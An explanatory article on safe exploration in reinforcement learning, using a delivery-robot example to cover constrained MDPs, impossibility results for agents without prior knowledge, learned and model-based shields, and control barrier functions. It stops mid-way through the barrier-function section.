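# Prior knowledge for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

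## What safe exploration is and what an agent could know beforehand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots or manage the cooling of data centres. Safe exploration is the part of the field concerned with how an agent can learn a task without doing serious damage in the process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines the aim as building agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Whether an agent can do this depends on its prior knowledge, which is anything that people give it, or that it learns, before it first acts in the environment where its mistakes could do damage.

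### Learning by trying

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each new state, given the previous state and the action. A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually without knowing the dynamics at the start.

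A delivery robot is learning routes on one floor of an office building. The floor is a grid with a stairwell in it. The state is the robot's current square, and the actions are moves to the four neighbouring squares. A delivery earns 50 points and each step loses 1. If the robot rolls into the stairwell, it falls and never works again. An error like this, which the agent cannot recover from by acting better later, is a catastrophe. Leike and colleagues built a similar example, a small grid island where a robot breaks if it enters the water. Unlike the office robot, theirs starts again after each accident.

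At first the robot has no estimate of what any move is worth. If it only repeats the first route that works, it may never find the corridor that halves the trip, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking actions whose results it does not know. In ε-greedy, a common method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot already has a good route, which runs beside the stairwell for five squares. On each of those squares, the chance of a random move over the edge is 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5 per cent. Twenty deliveries include about 100 such steps, so the robot has a roughly 92 per cent chance of falling at least once.

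Sophisticated exploration methods can still be dangerous. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out that some methods treat unexplored actions optimistically, which would make a stairwell attractive to a robot that had never visited it, and that a coherent bad plan can do more harm than random moves. This matters little in video games, and Saunders, Sastry and colleagues remark in *Trial without Error* (2017) that researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times while mastering an Atari game. By contrast, Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026) that each physical trial consumes time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan.

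### Constraints, and when they must hold

Researchers often write the safety requirement separately from the task. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the model a cost $c$, which the agent counts apart from the reward, and a limit $d$ on that cost. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

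$s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 at the step when it falls and 0 otherwise. Since the robot can fall only once, its expected cost without discounting is the probability that it ever falls. A limit of $d = 0.01$ therefore allows the robot at most a 1% chance of falling during its working life.

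A limit on average cost still allows high costs on some days. If the cost counts bumps against furniture and the limit is an average of 25 a day, a policy that causes 50 bumps on half of the days and none on the others satisfies it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. The stricter ones require, with probability one, that the total cost or the cost of every step stays below its limit. The agent usually gets a lower reward under these stricter constraints.

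The formula above applies to a single policy, but a learning agent goes through a long series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$. Safety after training requires only that the final policy keep its cost below $d$. Safe exploration requires safety during training, so every policy in the series must keep its cost below $d$, including the first. The robot may deliver parcels late for a month, for example, but it must not fall even on its first morning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to having to keep the agent safe while it is still learning to perform well.

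Many well-known algorithms meet only the weaker requirement, if they offer a guarantee at all. Of the methods Wachi and colleagues list for learning online under a limit on expected total cost, they credit only DOPE with a safety guarantee during training. Such guarantees are much more common among the methods that constrain every step.

### What the robot might need to know

Someone has to decide what counts as harm. A fall clearly does, but scuffing a wall may or may not, and the robot can't determine this from its sensors. In a CMDP, the cost function records these decisions. Writing that function is harder than it looks. Leike and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box. Its owner also expects it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people on the way. They call listing all such constraints explicitly labour-intensive and brittle.

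A robot with a perfect definition of harm may still not know which actions lead to it. To avoid falling down a stairwell, it needs to know where the stairwell is and how its own body moves. If it needs two squares to stop from full speed and is heading for the edge at full speed from one square away, it has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid falling. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) formalizes this distinction. The safe set contains the states that violate no constraint now, while the feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy will never violate one. An agent can leave the feasible set long before it violates a constraint. Saunders and colleagues observe that in the game of Pong, the critical error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

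An agent can also learn which actions are catastrophic by taking them. The agent in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) starts without a list of such actions and uses its mistakes to build a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions. The method suits an agent that survives its mistakes, unlike the delivery robot, which would not survive its first catastrophic action.

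An agent could also know one safe way to behave. The robot might stay on its charging dock, or shuttle along a single corridor that the staff have checked. A policy like this is called a fallback policy. The agent can switch to it at any time, and it need not be good at the task. The method in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) starts from control settings already known to be safe. For a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, a trivial choice is a setting that barely moves the arm. Some machines have no such easy option, such as a helicopter in the air, which cannot simply stop.

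Finally, the robot has to know how far evidence from one place carries to another. It has crossed forty squares without trouble; does that mean anything for the forty-first? The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) answers with a Lipschitz bound, a limit $L$ on how fast a safety measure $g$ can change with distance. If $g$ is at least $l$ at a visited point $s'$, then at any other point $s$

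$$g(s) \ge l - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert .$$

Let $g$ be the distance to the nearest drop, which can shrink by at most one metre for each metre travelled, so $L = 1$. If the robot measures at least 2.6 metres at one point and must stay half a metre from any drop, every point within 2.1 metres is safe, even if the robot has not visited it. The proof is by induction. The set of allowed states starts with states known to be safe and grows only by adding states that the inequality certifies from those already in the set, and the agent must stay within it. A useful value of $L$ would be much harder to find for a quantity like the grip of the floor, which can change abruptly where carpet meets wet tile.

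These kinds of knowledge can partly substitute for one another. A designer with a full account of what counts as harm and an exact model of the dynamics could compute a safe route before the robot moves, without needing a fallback policy or a Lipschitz bound. If the robot has only a fallback policy of staying in its dock, it is safe but learns nothing and makes no deliveries. To leave the dock safely, it needs some knowledge of what its moves will do, or some reason to think that the next square resembles the last.

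### Domain knowledge and its blurred border

Domain knowledge is prior knowledge about a particular task, written down by people who know the task. For the robot, it could be a floor plan with the stairwell marked, a table of stopping distances, or a rule to stay two squares away from any edge. According to the review of earlier work in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023), most methods for safe exploration rely on knowledge of the environment or its dynamics, known safety constraints, or expert guidance. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly describes prior knowledge as arguably the most effective route to safe exploration, though it is often specific to one task and not always available. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that switches to a hard-coded manoeuvre whenever it flies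 too close to the ground. They argue that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

An agent can also have prior knowledge that nobody wrote out for the task. The robot might have recordings of a human porter's rounds, or practice in another building. It might also have general knowledge. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book, and who needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

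The border between these cases is not sharp. An engineer can write a fallback policy by hand, but Wendl and colleagues obtain theirs by training on recorded data or in a simulator, and a simulator usually contains equations that engineers wrote. Terminology also varies. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karimpanal and colleagues use "domain prior" for what the agent extracts from policies it learned on earlier tasks, and they present it as an alternative to a hand-specified constraint or a ready-made safe policy. A practical way to tell the cases apart is to ask what somebody must redo when the robot moves to a new building. For example, somebody must redraw the floor plan, but the knowledge that wheeled machines do badly on stairs remains valid.

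### Two ways of framing the field

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided the existing work into two branches. Methods in the first branch change the objective. Some maximise the worst outcome instead of the average, some penalise risk, and some add constraints, as a CMDP does. The survey repeats an example in which one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but may earn only 44 + 2γ, while another earns 310 + 2γ every time. An agent that maximises the average chooses the first policy, even though its average is only 1 higher.

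Methods in the other branch keep the objective unchanged and modify how the agent explores. A few use a measure of risk to guide exploration. Most use external knowledge, which García and Fernández define as knowledge that does not come from the agent's interaction with the system. This knowledge can be a starting point for learning, a set of demonstrations from which to derive a policy, or advice given during learning by a teacher, who can be a person or a simple controller.

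The division matters because a new objective gives the robot no information about where the stairwell is. García and Fernández note that one method in the first branch, which penalises the probability of reaching an error state, has to visit such states repeatedly to estimate that probability. They also list as a drawback of constraints that they do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all undesirable states without some external knowledge. Plaut and colleagues give the reason in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024): for an agent that learns only by trying, any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster.

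In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI expected training to shift from simulators to the real world, and argued that the field should adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the argument with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

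Ray and colleagues also considered the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, since somebody must still specify the cost function. They replied that agents can learn cost functions from human data, as they already learn rewards, and conjectured that a prohibition would transfer between tasks better than a goal would. For example, "Do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They offered no experiment to support this conjecture. CMDPs are still in use, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them in its safety chapter before shields and recovery policies. Wendl and colleagues also build on them.

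The 2019 benchmark also showed that the formalism settles little about safety during training. Ray and colleagues tested algorithms on 18 simulated environments in which robots cross cluttered rooms. They compared PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignored the costs, with a version that adjusts a penalty in the way OpenAI describes for the car. By the end of training, the version with the penalty exceeded the cost limit by 2.6 per cent as much as plain PPO did and earned 24 per cent as much reward. Its average cost over the whole of training was 24.5 per cent of plain PPO's. The two cost figures are not directly comparable, because the second also includes cost that the limit allowed.

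That allowance came to 25 unsafe steps in each episode of 1,000. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at its limit would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the CMDP framework does not by itself describe how to explore within the constraints. They added that standard agents that build no model of their environment and store no past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them, which makes such agents unsuitable for a robot that a single fall would destroy.

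## Why an agent with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety

An agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, as García and Fernández noted in their 2015 survey. Most learning algorithms can tolerate this because they make up for early losses later, but the delivery robot cannot do so after a fall. Theorists have since proved what such an agent cannot guarantee and how much it would need to know to do better.

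### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a two-action example called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot undo its choice, and it observes nothing beforehand that would reveal which action is which.

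Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step, Hell gives nothing, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. The agent picks the first of its two actions with probability $p$. Its expected regret (the reward it loses relative to the best policy) is $1000p$ if the first action leads to Hell and $1000(1-p)$ if the second does. For any $p$, at least one of these is 500 or more. No algorithm can guarantee a lower expected regret, because every algorithm must use some $p$ on the first step, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can undo that choice.

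Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. In Heaven or Hell, every agent's worst-case average loss is at least half a point per step, however long it runs.

Adding a third action that keeps the agent where it is, for 0.3 points a step, would not solve the problem. An agent that always waits stays out of Hell but earns 0.7 points a step less than it would in Heaven. It can also rely on waiting only if it knows that waiting is safe, which means it already has a fallback policy. So an agent that knows nothing cannot guarantee safety, and an agent that knows only one safe action can guarantee safety but not good performance.

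Plaut and colleagues group research by how it avoids the problem. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because experimenters return it to the start after each attempt. A smaller group of papers gives the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact safety constraint or a policy that is always safe. A few papers, including their own, let the agent ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge at the start, but it starts with access to the mentor and a measure of which states are similar.

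Some researchers instead redefine success by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current situation. By that standard, an agent in Hell succeeds because all its actions are equally bad.

### An agent that may decline to act

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent observes a situation $x$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits to running a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining gives a reward of exactly 0. Committing gives an average reward of $r(x)$, which is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what reward it would have received by committing. For the delivery robot, $x$ might hold the slope and slipperiness of the floor ahead, and abstaining would mean staying put.

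The agent has three pieces of knowledge. It knows that abstaining is safe. It has a Lipschitz bound $L$ on how fast $r$ can change. Finally, it knows one situation, the origin, where committing pays more than 0. The origin stands for the conditions in which the earlier policy works well, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Regret is the total shortfall from the better choice in each round:

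$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max\{0,\,r(x_t)\}-y_t\,r(x_t)\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the agent commits in round $t$ and 0 if it abstains.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut's first theorem shows that this can make expected regret infinite. Suppose committing gives reward $r(x) = 1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, which is 1 at the origin and decreases with distance. If the agent commits in the first situation $x_1$, its regret is at least $L\lVert x_1\rVert - 1$, because abstaining would have given at least 0. Its expected regret is therefore at least $L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1$, which is infinite if the average distance from the origin is infinite.

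The average distance can be infinite even when most situations are familiar. Suppose the distance is at least $d$ with probability $1/d$, for every $d$ from 1 upwards. Half of all situations then lie within distance 2, but the rare ones are so remote that the mean is infinite. The proof also works, with small changes, for an agent that commits with a fixed probability or that first sits out a fixed number of rounds. No real machine does infinite damage, so the theorem is best read as a warning that harm in a few very unfamiliar situations can outweigh everything the agent gains in ordinary ones.

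Caution also has limits. In the second theorem, every situation the agent meets lies at distance $T$ from the origin. Suppose $L = 1$ and $T = 100$, and a fair coin decides between two worlds. In the harmless world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the dangerous world, it gives 1 at the origin but $1 - 100 = -99$ in the situations the agent meets. Both worlds satisfy the Lipschitz bound, and the agent cannot tell them apart until it commits, so it is equally likely to commit at some point in either world.

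- If the agent commits at some point, there is a probability of ½ that it is in the dangerous world, where that one step costs it 99 points by comparison with abstaining. Its expected loss is at least 49.5.
- If the agent never commits, there is a probability of ½ that it is in the harmless world, where it misses 1 point in each of 100 rounds. Its expected loss is 50.

An agent that commits in only some runs has an expected loss between those of the two cases, so it also loses at least 49.5 on average. Because this is an average over the two worlds, every agent loses at least 49.5 in at least one of them. In general, the average losses in the two cases are $(LT-1)/2$ and $T/2$. Both grow linearly with $T$, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

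The agent in this proof has all three pieces of knowledge, but they are not enough to show that committing is safe in any situation it meets. If committing gives a reward of 1 at the origin and $L = 1$, the agent can be sure of a reward of at least 0 only up to distance 1 from the origin, and every situation it meets is at distance 100. It can stay safe by abstaining in all 100 rounds, but then it does nothing useful.

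### How three facts make learning possible

If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the same three facts are enough for sublinear regret. Liaw and Plaut prove this with an algorithm that divides a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin into small cubes. The agent abstains when a situation falls outside these cubes. Within each cube, it commits and records the rewards until their average is clearly negative, after allowing for random noise and for differences within the cube. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

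The option to abstain lets the agent leave distant situations alone. The known good point and the Lipschitz bound together limit the damage inside the ball, because at distance $d$ committing always pays more than $-Ld$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 100$ the radius is about 4.6, so in one dimension a bad commit costs at most about 4.8 points, instead of the 99 in the second theorem. The Lipschitz bound also lets the agent judge a whole cube from a few samples. Without that bound, a good result at one point would carry no information about the point next to it. Without the good point, committing might be harmful everywhere, and the agent would have nowhere to begin. (Other methods with a safe fallback use a known slack, the margin by which the fallback stays within its limit, in place of a Lipschitz bound.)

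The algorithm still causes harm, since inside the ball it tries every new cube it meets, including the bad ones. What it guarantees is that each mistake is small enough for the agent to earn back. Apart from factors that depend on $L$ and on the noise, its expected regret grows no faster than

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the probability that a situation lies at distance $\ln T$ or more from the origin. For any fixed distribution this probability falls to zero as $T$ grows. In the second theorem it is always 1, which makes the whole expression linear.

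The exponent in the first term depends on $n$, the number of dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes $10^{n+2}$ times as many rounds, which is a factor of 1,000 in one dimension and a trillion in ten. The number of rounds grows this fast because the agent must learn about each cube separately. For $T = 100$, the ball contains about 43 cubes in one dimension, 670 in two and 6,500 in three, so even in two dimensions an agent could meet a new cube in each of its 100 rounds. Liaw and Plaut accept that their bound is most meaningful when there are few dimensions. A robot that represents its situation as a camera image has thousands of dimensions, unless somebody tells it which few features matter.

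The agent also needs values for $L$ and the noise level, and Liaw and Plaut note that both may be unknown in practice. Their model also doesn't fully capture the stairwell example, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss, however large, while the damage to a broken robot is permanent. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling such cases with states that the agent cannot leave.

### Agents that try everything

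Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than sublinear regret. It requires an agent to do as well as possible, in the long run, from the position it has reached. Earlier mistakes do not count, so an agent stuck in Hell still qualifies. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) require asymptotic optimality in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, since an agent without prior knowledge cannot rule any of these out. They proved that even an agent with this weaker goal ends up destroyed or "incapacitated".

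Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards. The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent never gets into a position where its value approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever.

The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent has pressed a button nine times, keeps getting the chance to press it again, and never does. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen and will see, except that a tenth press would bring maximal reward forever. In that environment, pressing the button has value 1. The No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1, so the gap between the two values never closes. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting requirement. It must press a tenth time and, by the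 same argument, an eleventh, and so on forever. The lemma also covers sequences of actions, as long as the agent keeps getting the chance to take them.

Suppose one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Since the agent never stops trying the sequence, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

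The only other possibility is that the agent stops encountering recognizable opportunities for destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word does not fit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself anyway. It also would not fit the delivery robot if someone locked the stairwell door, so this half of the theorem can describe ordinary safety for machines in enclosed surroundings.

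The theorem concerns an endless run and sets no limit on when the fatal attempt occurs, so an agent could work for years before making it. The theorem also covers only asymptotically optimal agents, and an agent need not be one. As an example of forgoing exploration, one of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

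A Bayesian agent can behave in the same way. It starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that the risky action will never give a reward of 1. At the first step, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward of 1 is 1 in 103. Another try would have a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

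The theorem does not apply to this agent, but the agent's caution comes entirely from its initial probabilities, which are a form of prior knowledge. With the same probabilities, it would also have taken the risky action on the first step. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

### How much harm it takes to find out

An agent that survives its accidents can at least learn from them. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculate how many accidents such an agent needs to learn from. In their simplest model, each action $a$ causes damage with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ that the agent does not know. Once an action causes damage, the agent never takes it again. Exposure is the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows.

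The number of tries $N$ up to and including the first damage follows a geometric distribution, so its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,\mu_a(1-\mu_a)^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

If an action causes harm 1 per cent of the time, an agent with no prior knowledge needs an average of 100 tries to see the first harm, but the number varies widely. The action has a 37 per cent chance of causing no harm in its first 100 tries and a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 300, so 100 tries without harm are weak evidence of safety. The agent drops each unsafe action only after it has caused one harm, so five such actions cause five harms.

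Castellano and colleagues state that unsafe events during training are unavoidable for an agent like theirs, which has no model of its environment. Their main result, however, is that the agent's total exposure to these events is finite. Regret in this kind of problem normally grows without limit, because an agent seeking the best action must keep checking the others, but here one accident is enough to rule an action out. If two of ten actions each cause an accident 1 per cent of the time, and the agent picks evenly among those it has not ruled out, it needs at most about 1,080 rounds on average to find both.

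If the designers tolerate a little damage, the agent must do more harm to identify an unsafe action, because one accident no longer shows that the action is unsafe and the agent must estimate how often it causes damage. Suppose that damage in up to 1 per cent of tries is acceptable, and that the agent should wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of the actions with a damage rate of 0.5 per cent or less. The bound that Castellano and colleagues give is then roughly 1,500 tries for an action just over the limit, or about 15 harms instead of one.

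Harm can also come several steps after its cause, as when a robot is moving too fast to stop. In a second model, Castellano and colleagues let the agent mark a state and action as unsafe if no later behaviour can rule out damage. The marks spread backwards from each accident to the choices that led to it. The average time the agent needs to find every unsafe choice is again finite, but it is longer when the damage appears later. The proof assumes that the agent can test any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real building.

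All these figures are for a learner that continues learning after an accident. A fleet of delivery robots that share their records could do this, but it would lose one robot for each unsafe action.

### A shield said to need no prior knowledge

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) present ADVICE as a shield that needs no prior knowledge of the environment, the task or the safety concern. This appears to contradict the argument above. They tested ADVICE on a simulated car that has to reach a goal, press a button or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. A collision ends the episode, and the next episode starts with an intact car.

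For the first 1,000 episodes, the car drives without a shield while ADVICE records what it does, including its crashes. An action counts as unsafe if it leads directly to a crash, and as safe if it reaches the goal or opens an episode. A neural network then learns to represent each combination of state and action by a few numbers, so that combinations with the same label lie close together. From episode 1,001, the shield looks up the five recorded examples closest to each action the agent proposes. By default, at least four of the five must be safe. Otherwise the shield looks for another action that passes, and if it finds none, the agent takes the original action. The required number rises after a run of crashes and falls when crashes are few.

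With the ADVICE shield switched on, the car still crashed about 50 to 58 times per 1,000 episodes in a task with randomly placed obstacles. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE has about 50 per cent fewer violations than competing methods. For the first 1,000 episodes, before the shield is switched on, they give only a curve in an appendix and no figure. Their main charts start at episode 1,000 with all counts reset to zero. If an unshielded car crashes about twice as often as a shielded one, those first 1,000 episodes would include 100 crashes or more. This estimate is rough because a new agent drives differently from one with 1,000 episodes of practice.

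ADVICE therefore reduces harm but does not guarantee safety without prior knowledge. It avoids the Heaven or Hell problem by assuming that the car can recover from every crash, and it uses the crashes to get the information that other methods require in advance. At the crash rate with the shield, a car that could crash only once would last an average of 17 to 20 episodes, but it would probably crash before the shield could be built.

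Another experiment by Bethell and colleagues shows this tradeoff. When they switched the shield on earlier, the car crashed fewer times before that point, but the shield had fewer examples to learn from and prevented fewer crashes afterwards.

ADVICE was also compared with a simpler shield that stores each fatal combination of state and action and then blocks it, the idea behind *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*. This shield never blocked an action during training. The car's state consists of about 32 distance readings, and even after rounding to one decimal place, the same readings never recurred with the same action. An agent with detailed sensor readings learns almost nothing from an accident unless it can tell which other situations are similar. ADVICE learns a measure of similarity from its crashes, but nothing guarantees that the measure is right for situations unlike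 the recorded ones.

Learned shields can still be useful where accidents do little harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a shield that improved during training led to about as many violations as an "oracle" shield in most of the environments tested, and that an agent without a shield was generally less safe. The learned shield was also more conservative than the oracle, so it restricted exploration more. These violations were totalled over the whole of training, so a low total does not guarantee safety in the first episode.

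Bethell and colleagues also transferred a finished ADVICE shield to a second task, where the obstacles had a fixed layout. The shield cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. The agent had this shield from the first episode of the second task, but the shield was prior knowledge that the agent had acquired by crashing in the first task.

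## Rules and models written by designers

The ADVICE car had to crash before it could get a shield, because its builders gave it neither a list of dangerous actions nor a model of how it moves. Engineers who work with expensive machines usually write down this information beforehand. The delivery robot's floor plan shows which places it must avoid, and its table of stopping distances shows which moves would take it into them.

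Written knowledge, such as the statement "each move ends in the chosen square or in one next to it", can also serve as the premise of a proof. The proof applies as long as the premise is true, even before the robot has learned anything about deliveries.

### From a safety rule to a blocked action

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, explains how designers build a shield from a rule and a model. The rule marks certain states as unsafe, such as every square of the stairwell. The model describes only the dynamics that matter for safety, so it includes the robot's position and speed but not the address on the parcel. Leaving out such details keeps the model small, which helps because the designers' software has to work through every state. Current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

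The software then computes how risky each action is. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$, if the agent behaves as safely as it can. For an unsafe state this probability is 1, and for every other state $x_0(s) = 0$. For longer horizons,

$$x_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s'),\qquad x_h(s)=\min_a x_h(s,a),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The first equation averages the risk over the states in which an action could end, and the second picks the least risky action. The software starts with one step and works upwards. It stops at a finite horizon because, over an endless run, even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty. Designers might choose the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

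Finally, the designers set a permitted risk $\varepsilon$, and the shield allows an action only if $x_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing program, but they can harm the agent's learning unless the program credits each reward to the action the machine actually took.

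Designers who don't know how likely each outcome is can treat the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst one. The software then works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the opponent can move it into an unsafe state or one already marked as dangerous, and it repeats this until it finds no more. A shield that keeps the agent out of all these states gives an absolute guarantee of safety, as long as the model is correct.

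The article demonstrates both kinds of shield on a simulated delivery drone. In one test, a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver parcels in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hardest part of the task. In another test, wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent, and the shields look 20 steps ahead. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone learned to fly around a building, which lowered its reward. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did, and learned faster than with $\varepsilon = 0$ or no shield.

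### A sound calculation from a wrong number

Suppose the delivery robot's corridor is two squares wide, and the stairwell runs along one side for five squares. The lane beside the stairwell is quicker. In the designers' model, each move onto a square in that lane has a 0.04 chance of sliding the robot over the edge, while moves in the other lane carry no risk. The permitted risk is 0.05.

If the robot moves into the lane by the edge, it falls immediately with probability 0.04. Otherwise it can step back into the safe lane, where its risk is zero. The risk of the move is therefore 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.04, however far ahead the shield looks, and the shield allows the move.

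The same calculation applies to each further square along the edge. A robot that stays in the quick lane makes five permitted moves and falls with probability $1 - 0.96^5$, or 18 per cent. The overview article acknowledges that its shields check only whether the agent can still be safe from now on and do not count the risks it has already taken. Shields that count past risks are harder to compute and tend to be more conservative.

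Now suppose somebody has polished the floor, and the true chance of a slide is 0.3. The shield still computes 0.04 and allows the move, although the true risk is six times the limit. Over five squares, the robot falls with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. The shield's arithmetic is correct, but its model contains the wrong chance of a slide. Any shield depends on the accuracy of its model in this way, and it also cannot ensure that the robot's camera recognises the stairwell.

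A worst-case shield would have prevented this accident, because it treats a slide as possible on any move towards the edge. However, it would also keep the robot out of the quick lane permanently, and in a corridor one square wide, the robot could never pass the stairwell. The shield still depends on the floor plan in its model, so it would not protect the robot from a second stairwell missing from that plan.

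### Speed limits near an edge

Shields that list every state suit grids better than they suit moving bodies, whose position changes continuously. For such machines, control engineers often use a control barrier function. The designers write a function $h(q)$ of the machine's position $q$ that is positive at safe positions, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The machine's velocity $v$ must then satisfy

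$$\nabla h(q)^{\top} v \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(q).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The inequality limits how fast the machine can use up its safety margin, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

For the delivery robot, let the margin $h$ be the distance to the nearest edge minus half a metre, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The robot may then approach the edge at up to 2 metres per second when its margin is 2 metres, at up to 0.5 metres per second when its margin is 0.5 metres, and not at all when its margin is zero. If the robot satisfies the inequality at every moment, its margin after time $t$ is at least $h(q_0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

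A safety filter enforces the inequality by changing the proposed velocity as little as possible. Whenever the proposed velocity $v$ breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h(q) - \nabla h(q)^{\top} v}{\lVert \nabla h(q)\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla h(q).$$

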